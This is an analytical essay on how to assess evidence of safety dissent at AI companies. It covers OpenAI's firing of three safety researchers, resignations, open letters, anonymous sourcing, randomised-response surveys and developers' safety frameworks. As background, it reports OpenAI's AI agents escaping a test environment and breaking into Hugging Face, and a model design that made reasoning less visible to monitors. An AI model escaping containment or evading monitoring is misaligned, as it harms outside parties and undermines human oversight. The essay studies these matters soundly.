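The dismissals followed a security incident that July, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two non-profit safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was the technical contact for that inquiry, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

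On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had been arguing inside OpenAI that companies should keep that reasoning readable.

The Journal later reconstructed what happened next in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

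OpenAI's fullest public explanation is a statement of 9 October, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

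On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that their outside contacts had been part of their jobs, that Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident, and that none of them was The Information's source.

| Claim | OpenAI | The researchers | Grade | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
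| Korbak used Signal for work | The company had not approved Signal | Korbak agrees that he used it and calls disappearing messages good security practice | Corroborated | Already settled, but the messaging rules in force would show whether he broke one |
| They mishandled sensitive information | Yes, more than once | They never shared confidential information outside the company | Alleged | The policies, the investigators' findings and any surviving messages |
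| One of them was The Information's source | No public accusation | All three deny it | Unknown | The identity of the source, which journalists would normally protect |
| Wang misused an executive's inbox | The access itself was not a problem | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | Unknown | The inbox's access log and her requests to the IT department |
| Someone wrongly shared a board-level memo | No public statement | They heard this as a rumour, and OpenAI never raised it with them | Unknown | The memo's distribution list and access log |
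| OpenAI fired them for their safety work | No | Yes | Alleged | Messages between the managers who made the decision, and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases |

Both sides accept that the three had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and OpenAI's statement praised their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". This agreement is good evidence that there was internal criticism. The two sides mainly dispute whether it led to the dismissals.

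Only some of that criticism counts as safety dissent, which requires an objection to a particular decision. Korbak's counts because he told colleagues that METR would not get enough access for its Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni's proposal that companies should avoid hard-to-monitor designs would count if OpenAI was deciding whether to use one. Wang's main concern, that AI development as a whole was moving too fast, is a general opinion and does not count.

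The claims about sensitive information may conflict less than they seem to. "Mishandled" could mean passing a secret to an outsider, or discussing permitted material with an authorised person on an unapproved app. Korbak's job was to help outsiders examine internal records, so whether he broke a rule depends on what OpenAI had authorised him to share. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the inquiry, whereas the company called them clear. Dated copies of the policies would resolve much of this disagreement.

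OpenAI appears to have told the researchers little in private. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI fired him over "the way I communicated with METR" without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni said managers told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to her without linking the dismissals to communication with METR. Either the managers gave reasons that the company didn't repeat in public, or the researchers misunderstood or misreported what they were told.

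The researchers' account is also incomplete. Their letter of 8 October doesn't mention Signal, although Korbak and Balesni later told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had cited disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI was therefore right that the letter left something out, but nobody has established that using Signal was the "significant breach of trust". The company said only that Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

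If the Signal chats have been deleted, neither side can use them as evidence, whether for OpenAI's claim that secrets left the company or for Korbak and Balesni's that none did.

### Was safety the reason for the dismissals?

OpenAI's denial that it punished dissent and the researchers' denial of a leak are both weak evidence, since each side would probably have denied the accusation even if it were true. Wang's account of the inbox is somewhat stronger evidence because she gave details that OpenAI could check against its own records. She said that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and that she told the executive within minutes of opening the email. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted her.

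The lack of a detailed public explanation is weak evidence that the stated reasons were false, because employers often have legal grounds for saying little. The blogger thezvi concedes this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* but argues that OpenAI's history justifies suspicion. OpenAI had fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* that it wasn't clear what the information was. Aschenbrenner later said that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, but also that OpenAI had told him exactly which action got him fired.

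The timing is suggestive because OpenAI fired three prominent safety advocates at once, and two of them had just worked on an embarrassing investigation. But staff who press for outside scrutiny are also likely to talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so they would break rules about outside contact more often even if managers didn't object to their opinions.

A better test would compare the three with colleagues who did similar things. The Journal reported that OpenAI called in other employees during the leak investigation. The researchers' explanation would become more likely if some of those employees had also used Signal with outsiders but had not criticised the company and kept their jobs, and less likely if OpenAI fired or disciplined them too.

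The two explanations could both be partly true if OpenAI found real violations but treated them more severely because the people involved were a nuisance. Balesni said part of him wished for a less sinister explanation, that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

News coverage of the dispute provides little independent confirmation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) both relied mainly on the researchers' letter and posts and on OpenAI's statement. METR, which could have confirmed or corrected Korbak's account of their contacts, declined to comment to NPR. It has since hired Greenblatt, which connects it more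 closely to one side.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a firing offence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the members set a deadline of 13 November and also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. A specific answer would be far more useful than another general statement, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel OpenAI to give one.

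The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Outsiders could check this prediction. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so it did not end that work.

The assessors' access was still narrow. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them could read OpenAI's internal chat, and one critic said only two seemed able to talk to employees. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Balesni, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalled that auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. The limits may therefore have had little to do with the dismissals.

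Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make future dissent harder to find. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His report is second-hand and supports his side of the dispute, but it fits Morrison and Milliken's account of how silence spreads. From October 2026, a lack of recorded objections at OpenAI is probably weaker evidence of agreement than before.

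### When the two sides can't agree who ended the job

OpenAI and the three researchers at least agree that OpenAI fired them. When Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research team, left the company in December 2020, she and Google disagreed about whether it had fired her.

Gebru had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models. Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, which included telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google said it accepted her resignation and ended her employment immediately, but Gebru said Google had fired her.

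Timnit Gebru and Google broadly agree on the emails they exchanged, but disagree about whether her conditional offer to leave later was a resignation. A researcher counting departures would have to record hers as a resignation or a dismissal, and either label would leave out the conditional offer and the dispute over it.

The reason for Gebru's departure is also disputed, and the paper was only one source of the conflict. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication because it ignored relevant research. When Google ended her employment early, it also cited an email in which she had complained to colleagues about how the company treated women and minority staff.

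Even so, her objection is easier to reconstruct than those of the OpenAI researchers. It concerned one decision about one paper, which she and her co-authors published in 2021, so anyone can read what Google wanted withdrawn. The information that the three OpenAI researchers allegedly mishandled is not public.

### Departures with a stated safety reason

Some former employees say publicly that they left over safety concerns. This is good evidence of discontent, but they often describe the company's culture or direction without naming a decision they opposed.

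Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team was working on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities. In these complaints, he didn't name a model that he thought OpenAI should have held back.

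Leike's most specific complaint was that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report, says the promise covered four years. Leike left less than a year after OpenAI made it, so even if the team was short of computing power by then, OpenAI could still have kept its promise later. A researcher would need the team's requests and the replies to establish that someone decided to withhold the computing power.

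Leike announced his departure from OpenAI on a Tuesday and gave his reasons that Friday, so his statement is close to a contemporaneous record. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a competitor. The move may have given him an interest in criticising OpenAI, but someone with his stated concerns might also have made it because of them.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a much larger audience. In posts quoted in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was concerned that competition would lead companies to cut corners.

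Coxon was therefore objecting to the race itself. His statement doesn't show that he or anyone else at Anthropic opposed a particular release. Two headlines could give readers a different impression. The title of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower, a word many readers will associate with exposing specific wrongdoing. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he spent only four months of that time at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI.

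Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that he still held stock from OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence of sincerity, because someone who only wanted attention could have waited for them, but it doesn't show how much he knew about Anthropic's decisions.

Coxon also claimed that executives who sound measured in the press had expressed fear to him privately. If so, their public statements understate their concern, much as in Kuran's model of people who conceal what they think. But Coxon didn't name them, and someone can fear AI in general without opposing a particular release. An interviewer could ask him which decisions the executives were discussing.

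### How an explanation changes after someone leaves

Several senior OpenAI staff left in late 2020 and early 2021 to found Anthropic. In its first public explanation, in December 2020, OpenAI said that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI said it supported the move and mentioned no dispute.

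Amodei said more once Anthropic was established. In a November 2024 podcast interview, he denied that he had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, the decision outsiders had most often blamed for the exit. He said he and his colleagues had their own vision of how to develop AI safely, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. He was describing a disagreement about the company's direction.

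In April 2026 the New Yorker reported on Amodei's private notes, in which he blamed Altman himself for OpenAI's problems. The notes make the dispute look more personal than either earlier explanation did.

These accounts may all be accurate but incomplete. Someone who leaves because he distrusts his boss may also want to do more research, and may mention only the research when he leaves. In 2020 Amodei had good reasons to avoid a quarrel, since he was starting a company and still had friends at OpenAI. By 2026 he was running Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and an account that made Altman look untrustworthy helped the company.

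Anything Amodei wrote before leaving predates the commercial rivalry that may have influenced his later interviews, so the notes are better evidence of his thinking in 2020. They still give only his side of his conflict with Altman, and someone may have selected which notes reached the magazine. They show that Amodei distrusted Altman, but not that the others who left with him left for the same reason.

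A historian working in January 2021 would have had little basis for suspecting a conflict. They should have graded the founders' reasons as "unknown" rather than "no disagreement".

### Counting departures

Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who left OpenAI in roughly the three months to mid-May 2024, and called this a sign that the company's safety culture was hollowing out. The eight included Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. Transformer quoted a safety reason for leaving from only two of the other six, Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI, which is a prediction about its conduct.

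Whether eight departures is a large number depends on how many staff known for safety concerns OpenAI had. Suppose that 15% of staff leave in a normal year and that they decide independently. If OpenAI had 100 such staff, about four would leave in a typical three months, and the chance of eight or more leaving would be about 4%. If it had 200, the chance would be almost 50%. The turnover rate and staff numbers are invented because OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones.

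A surprisingly high number of departures might not reflect a shared objection. Colleagues often follow one another to a new employer, and staff may leave because a competitor offers more money or because the company closes their team. Comparing the departure rates of safety researchers and other researchers at the same company would help to distinguish a safety dispute from a wider rise in departures.

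Transformer also reported that ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of research grants by the Superalignment team, and only three of them still worked at OpenAI five months later. This figure is more useful because the size of the group is known and OpenAI published the list before most of the departures. At the invented turnover rate, fewer than one of the ten would have left in that time. This is much stronger evidence that something unusual happened to the people around that team, though a journalist might choose such a list because so many people on it had left. It doesn't explain why each of them left.

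The number of departures is also a poor measure of how many people objected. Suppose 30 employees at one company oppose a release and two resign, while at another company five oppose a release and all resign. Anyone counting resignations would conclude that the second company had more dissent, although six times as many people objected at the first. People with savings, other job offers or no visa to protect can leave more easily, so those who resign aren't a representative sample of those who object.

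Some critics stay and speak openly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. A count of resignations would include Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, but not Hubinger.

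Other objections stay inside the company for months. The House members' letter cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, it describes an objection to a specific practice, along with a reason and a reply, which is more than Leike's or Coxon's resignation statement provides. To find such cases, researchers have to look for people who objected to a decision before they look at departures.

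## Do open letters and anonymous sources show how many object?

Employees who object to a decision but keep their jobs sometimes sign an open letter or talk to a reporter anonymously. Either can show that someone objected, but to estimate how many did, a researcher also needs to know how many people could have signed or spoken and why the rest didn't.

### The letter that almost everyone signed

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened in an open letter to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. Around 500 people signed initially, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*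 (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

The letter isn't safety dissent, because the signatories didn't object on grounds of risk. But it seems to limit how many people could have been on the other side. If 747 people supported Altman, at most 23 can have agreed with the board.

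That reasoning fails for at least one signatory. Ilya Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman (Fortune, 2023). He reportedly signed because he feared the company would collapse, not because he trusted Altman again.

Other employees had financial reasons to sign. They were about to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune considered the sale almost certain to fall through without Altman. According to Wccftech, Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Both articles draw on the same Business Insider report, so they count as one source, and neither gives the number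 of staff who felt pressured.

Helen Toner gave a similar explanation in a May 2024 podcast interview. According to Techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, she said staff heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the company's destruction. She also said many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. Toner was defending her own vote, but her explanation fits Sutskever's behaviour.

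Pressure to sign probably grew with the list. Once 700 people had signed, anyone who had not belonged to a small group that a returning chief executive could identify. Kuran's model predicts that people will hide their preferences in this situation. The first 500 signatures are therefore better evidence of opinion than the last 200, although several executives signed early and their staff may have felt obliged to follow.

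There is also good reason to think most of the support was sincere. Some employees signed although losing their jobs could have cost them the right to stay in the country. AIPressRoom quotes Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, as writing that he was on a visa "that I will lose if I resign". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concluded that a vast majority of employees would rather work at a more traditional start-up than at the cautious organisation the board was supposed to protect. The directors had also explained almost nothing, which gave staff a reason to distrust them without prompting from managers.

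A former employee described the threat to join Microsoft as "sort of a bluff". The remark casts more doubt on whether employees would have left than on whether they wanted Altman back, because someone could want his return without meaning to leave.

The letter is good evidence that most staff preferred Altman's return to the collapse of the company. It is unknown how many would have accepted his dismissal if the board had explained it. The 23 people who hadn't signed didn't necessarily side with the board, since some may have been ill, travelling or unwilling to sign anything.

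### A letter that the companies welcomed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that work.

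A launch-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In October, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. The extra 64 probably signed after launch day.

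OpenAI's staff total is less certain. Palazzolo gives roughly 4,500 employees in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated on 16 July 2026, which would make 394 signatories 8.8% of the staff. But Fortune (2026) cited a March report that gave the same figure and said OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI had hired at an even pace towards that target, it would have had about 6,100 employees at the end of July, and the signatories would be 6.5% of the staff.

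Anthropic's launch-day signatories equaled about 10% of the 5,300 employees it had two months later. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that headcount from the company's stock market filing. The share on launch day was probably slightly higher, because the company was growing quickly.

These shares measure how many staff signed, not how many opposed their employers. The signatories made a request to the government and didn't object to any company's decision. Their employers also agreed with them. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing AI development, and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

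Management's endorsement of a letter makes a signature weaker evidence of dissent because it gives employees who don't object more reason to sign. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees oppose one of its decisions, and 20 of them sign a letter. If management dislikes the letter, perhaps 18 of the other 900 employees also sign, so opponents make up 53% of the signatories. If executives sign first and the company welcomes the letter, 72 of the 900 might sign, and the same 20 opponents would make up only 22% of the signatories. In this second hypothetical case, 9.2% of the staff sign, which is close to the higher estimate for OpenAI.

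The signatories include people with very different views of their employers. Both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest that September, signed. Signatories also disagreed about pacing itself, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow down "a deadly race" to survive.

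The letter's wording allowed this mixture. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or asking for a slowdown now. CNN nevertheless described employees as "calling for a slowdown" in its headline on Gold's article. A reader relying on that headline would count more than 1,000 people as supporters of a slowdown, which the signatories had not requested.

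Even with the endorsements, 267 of the launch-day signatories (24%) withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others attention from strangers. Researchers could compare the share of anonymous signatures at companies that endorsed the statement with the share at Meta, which declined to comment.

A letter is more informative when it concerns a decision that the signatories' own executives have to make. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* describes one that hundreds of employees signed in 2026. They urged their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands for permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The signatures show what these employees thought about a specific question. But the word "continue" implies that they thought their leaders were already refusing,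 so they may have been supporting current policy.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) on 24 November 2026. The article attributes its main claims to different groups of people.

| Claim | Who made it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Many employees no longer believe that the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released | More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates | How many of the sources are employees, and how many hold this view themselves |
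| The companies should stop training new models entirely | Some insiders | How many, and at which company |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean | How many, and which decisions they had in mind |
| Executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are | "Multiple" employees of leading AI companies | Which companies |
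| Models smarter than people will be able to trick them | One researcher | The researcher's employer |

Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic did not deny that employees were worried. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

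The replies make it harder to call the employees' view dissent. The models were still unreleased, so an employee who thought they should stay unreleased may have agreed with the current decision and feared a later decision to release them. Those who wanted training to stop more clearly disagreed with their employers, but the article doesn't identify a training run they opposed.

The debate is corroborated, since people at both companies had already expressed similar fears under their own names. The claim that "many" employees hold the view is best graded as alleged, and the proportion is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic had at least 9,800 employees between them, so two dozen sources would be about one in 400 even if all of them worked there and shared the view. That is far too few to establish how common the view was. Nor is one in 400 an estimate of the share who held it, because the sources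 were also describing colleagues who had not spoken to Axios.

Reporters look for people who know about a dispute, and a worried employee has more reason to risk talking than a satisfied one, so their sources aren't a random sample of the staff. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees are worried, and that 20 of them and nine of the others talk to a reporter. Then 69% of the reporter's 29 sources are worried, compared with 10% of the staff. If 500 employees were worried but were less willing to talk, the reporter could end up with the same 29 people. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of sources whether the worried employees are a small, vocal minority or half the company.

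Anonymous sources may also be counting the same colleagues. If three sources each know ten worried colleagues, they could be describing 30 people or the same ten people on one team. The reporter and the sources may not realise the overlap, because the sources don't know who else has spoken. The reporter could ask each source, in confidence, which teams the worried colleagues belong to and how the source knows what they think. An article can report the answers without identifying anyone, for example by saying that the worried colleagues came from at least six teams.

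### One claim in three articles

The Axios article opened with the claim, attributed to people familiar with the debates, that many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released. Other outlets soon retold the story. Daily Sabah kept "many employees" but wrote that they were "questioning" whether the technology had become too powerful to release, which is less definite.

The claim became stronger in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, which began by reporting that "AI staffers" at the two companies "have warned" that the models are too dangerous to release. The article dropped the word "many" and said employees had issued a warning, whereas the sources had described what employees believed. It also reported that Senator Brian Schatz had called the alarm nearly universal. The claim had grown from an unmeasured "many" to nearly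 everyone within a day or so, although neither outlet had interviewed another employee.

Mint also changed the claim, reporting that researchers and executives were "divided" over whether development should continue. Axios had described debates inside the companies and employees who distrusted executives, but not two opposing camps. The three later articles all depend on Axios, so they add almost no evidence for the original claim, though a historian who found all four articles in a database might count four reports of a revolt.

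IBTimes UK included one new piece of testimony, from the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies had begun to shift in June. This could be independent evidence, but his acquaintances may include some of Axios's sources. He and Mills would have to compare names to find out, and both have probably promised not to reveal them.

### What a better estimate would need

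A survey could measure how many employees objected to a decision, which letters and interviews can't. An outside researcher would need a complete list of the employees who knew about a particular decision before the company made it, and would invite all of them or a random sample. The researcher should ask separate questions about whether each person opposed the decision, whether risk was the reason, and whether they told anyone. The answers would distinguish people who dissented from those who silently went along.

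The researcher must also report how many people didn't reply. Suppose that 600 employees receive the survey, 300 answer, and 60 of those, or 20%, say they opposed a release. The true share among all 600 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the people who didn't reply opposed the release, to 60%, if all of them did.

Employees may not believe that a survey is anonymous, especially if they work on a small team. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, addresses this by adding chance to the answers. In one version, each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must answer "yes", anyone who rolls a six must answer "no", and everyone else tells the truth. If *p* is the share of people who opposed the release, the expected share of "yes" answers is

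1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

Suppose that 600 randomly chosen employees take part and 180 of them, or 30%, answer "yes". Subtracting 1/6 from 0.30 and dividing by 4/6 gives *p* = 0.20, so about 20% opposed the release. The margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 3 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly.

In this example, 100 of the 180 people who answered "yes" opposed the release, and the other 80 answered "yes" only because their die roll required it. A manager who obtained the answers could not prove that any one of them was an opponent. But the protection is incomplete, because an employee's "yes" would raise the probability that they were an opponent from 20% to 56%.

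The method also depends on people following the instructions. Someone who rolls a one may refuse to answer "yes" because it looks disloyal. If everyone who rolled a one refused, only 80 people would answer "yes" and the formula would give an impossible −5%. If only some refused, the result would look plausible but be too low.

### Naming someone who has not spoken

A survey can estimate how many people objected without naming any of them, but reconstructing a single decision often points to individuals. Some objected under their own names, as Coxon did when he resigned. Others are inferred dissenters, identified by a researcher from clues such as a missing signature or a sudden change of job.

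If such an inference is published, the person could lose a job, a visa or the trust of colleagues. Leaving out the name may not be enough to prevent this. A description such as "a safety researcher who joined from a London lab last spring" may fit only one person, and managers can check it against records the writer has never seen. Before publishing even an anonymous description, the writer should consider what somebody inside the company could work out from it.

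The inference may also be wrong. If a researcher names five people and is 80% sure about each, the chance that all five are right is only 33%, if the errors are independent. In 2023 someone with OpenAI's staff list could have subtracted the 747 signatories and published the remaining 23 names as Altman's opponents. Anyone on that list who had just been on holiday could have faced reprisals for an opinion they didn't hold.

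Anyone who may be named should see the evidence first and have time to answer it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had "no chance to respond to what we believe is a mistaken assumption" in the rumour about a board-level memo. Reporters and historians can make the same mistake with flattering claims, since a person they describe as a brave objector may have supported the decision.

The request for comment should go to the person's private address, because a message to a work account could alert the employer. The researcher should publish any denial beside the claim that names the person, even though a frightened dissenter would also deny it. Executives who made the decision have a weaker claim to anonymity because they are accountable for it, but they should also be able to answer any allegation that they overruled someone.

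Time reduces some of these risks. The Supreme Court justices who dropped their objections in the 1920s were long dead when the docket books became available, so scholars could name them. For a release from last year, a writer can usually report that two members of the safety team objected without naming them.

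## How do AI developers differ in what they disclose about disagreement?

Outsiders can usually learn who approves a release at a major AI developer, but they can seldom learn what happens to the objections of people who advised against it. The table compares what six companies have published on both points.

The first row comes from Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other rows rely mainly on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks as they stood before February 2026. "Not found" means they found no mention of the matter in the framework, and "not assessed" means they did not look for it.

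| Company, framework and date | Who decides on release | Can they overrule safety advice? | Is an overruling or minority view recorded or published? | How can staff raise concerns? | Is that policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Internal feedback goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with no promise to publish it | Anonymous or named reports of breaches, with protection from retaliation | Main terms |
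| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Company leaders, whom the board can reverse | Yes | Promises to publish its reasons for major releases; minority views not assessed | Through a whistleblower policy | Yes, in a separate document |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Not found | Not assessed | Not found | Not found |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A leadership team | No standing adviser to overrule | Not assessed | Not found | Not found |
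| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No clear procedure | Not found | Not assessed | Whistleblower protection, including for some reports to government | Main terms |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Designated senior executives | Not found | Not assessed | Existing company channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation | Main terms |

OpenAI's arrangement is the most likely of the six to leave a record when leaders overrule safety advice. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then make the decision, and they can decide without the group's involvement. If the group advised against a release that went ahead, there should be records of both the recommendation and the decision, which a court could request.

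At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, is one of the two people who decide whether to go ahead. The policy has no rule for when they disagree, so outsiders would see one joint decision whether the two agreed immediately or after a long argument. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

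*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) reported that senior staff and committees still made the most important release decisions, even as AI agents took over much of the research and its review. But the procedures in the table may be out of date. OpenAI, for example, said that month that it had adopted new safety requirements.

Anthropic's reporting channel is also limited to possible breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the company is following a bad policy has no breach to report. Homewood and colleagues describe this difference between compliance and adequacy. She can still comment on the company's risk reports, but those comments go to executives, the board and the Trust.

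Even advocates of more disclosure have tended to overlook disagreement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that companies should report about the models they use internally. The list covers incident reporting, staff rules and audits, but has no item for staff objections or overruled advice.

### Scores for speaking up

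Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, including whether the company has a strong "speak-up culture". A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 90% means it covers it comprehensively.

Anthropic scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25%, and Google DeepMind and Meta 0%. Anthropic's score was based on an earlier version of its policy, which promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and limits on non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less according to the study's table, although its text gives the number as eight.

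These scores cover only written commitments in the safety framework itself. A reporting system described in a company's general code of conduct would score nothing, and OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns didn't count. The 0% scores for Google DeepMind and Meta therefore don't show that their staff have nowhere to take a concern.

A high score can also mislead, because a developer may not keep its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A developer could also break a promise to protect whistleblowers, and outsiders would find that much harder to notice than a missing document. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone independently checks developers' governance,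 as opposed to their models and computer security.

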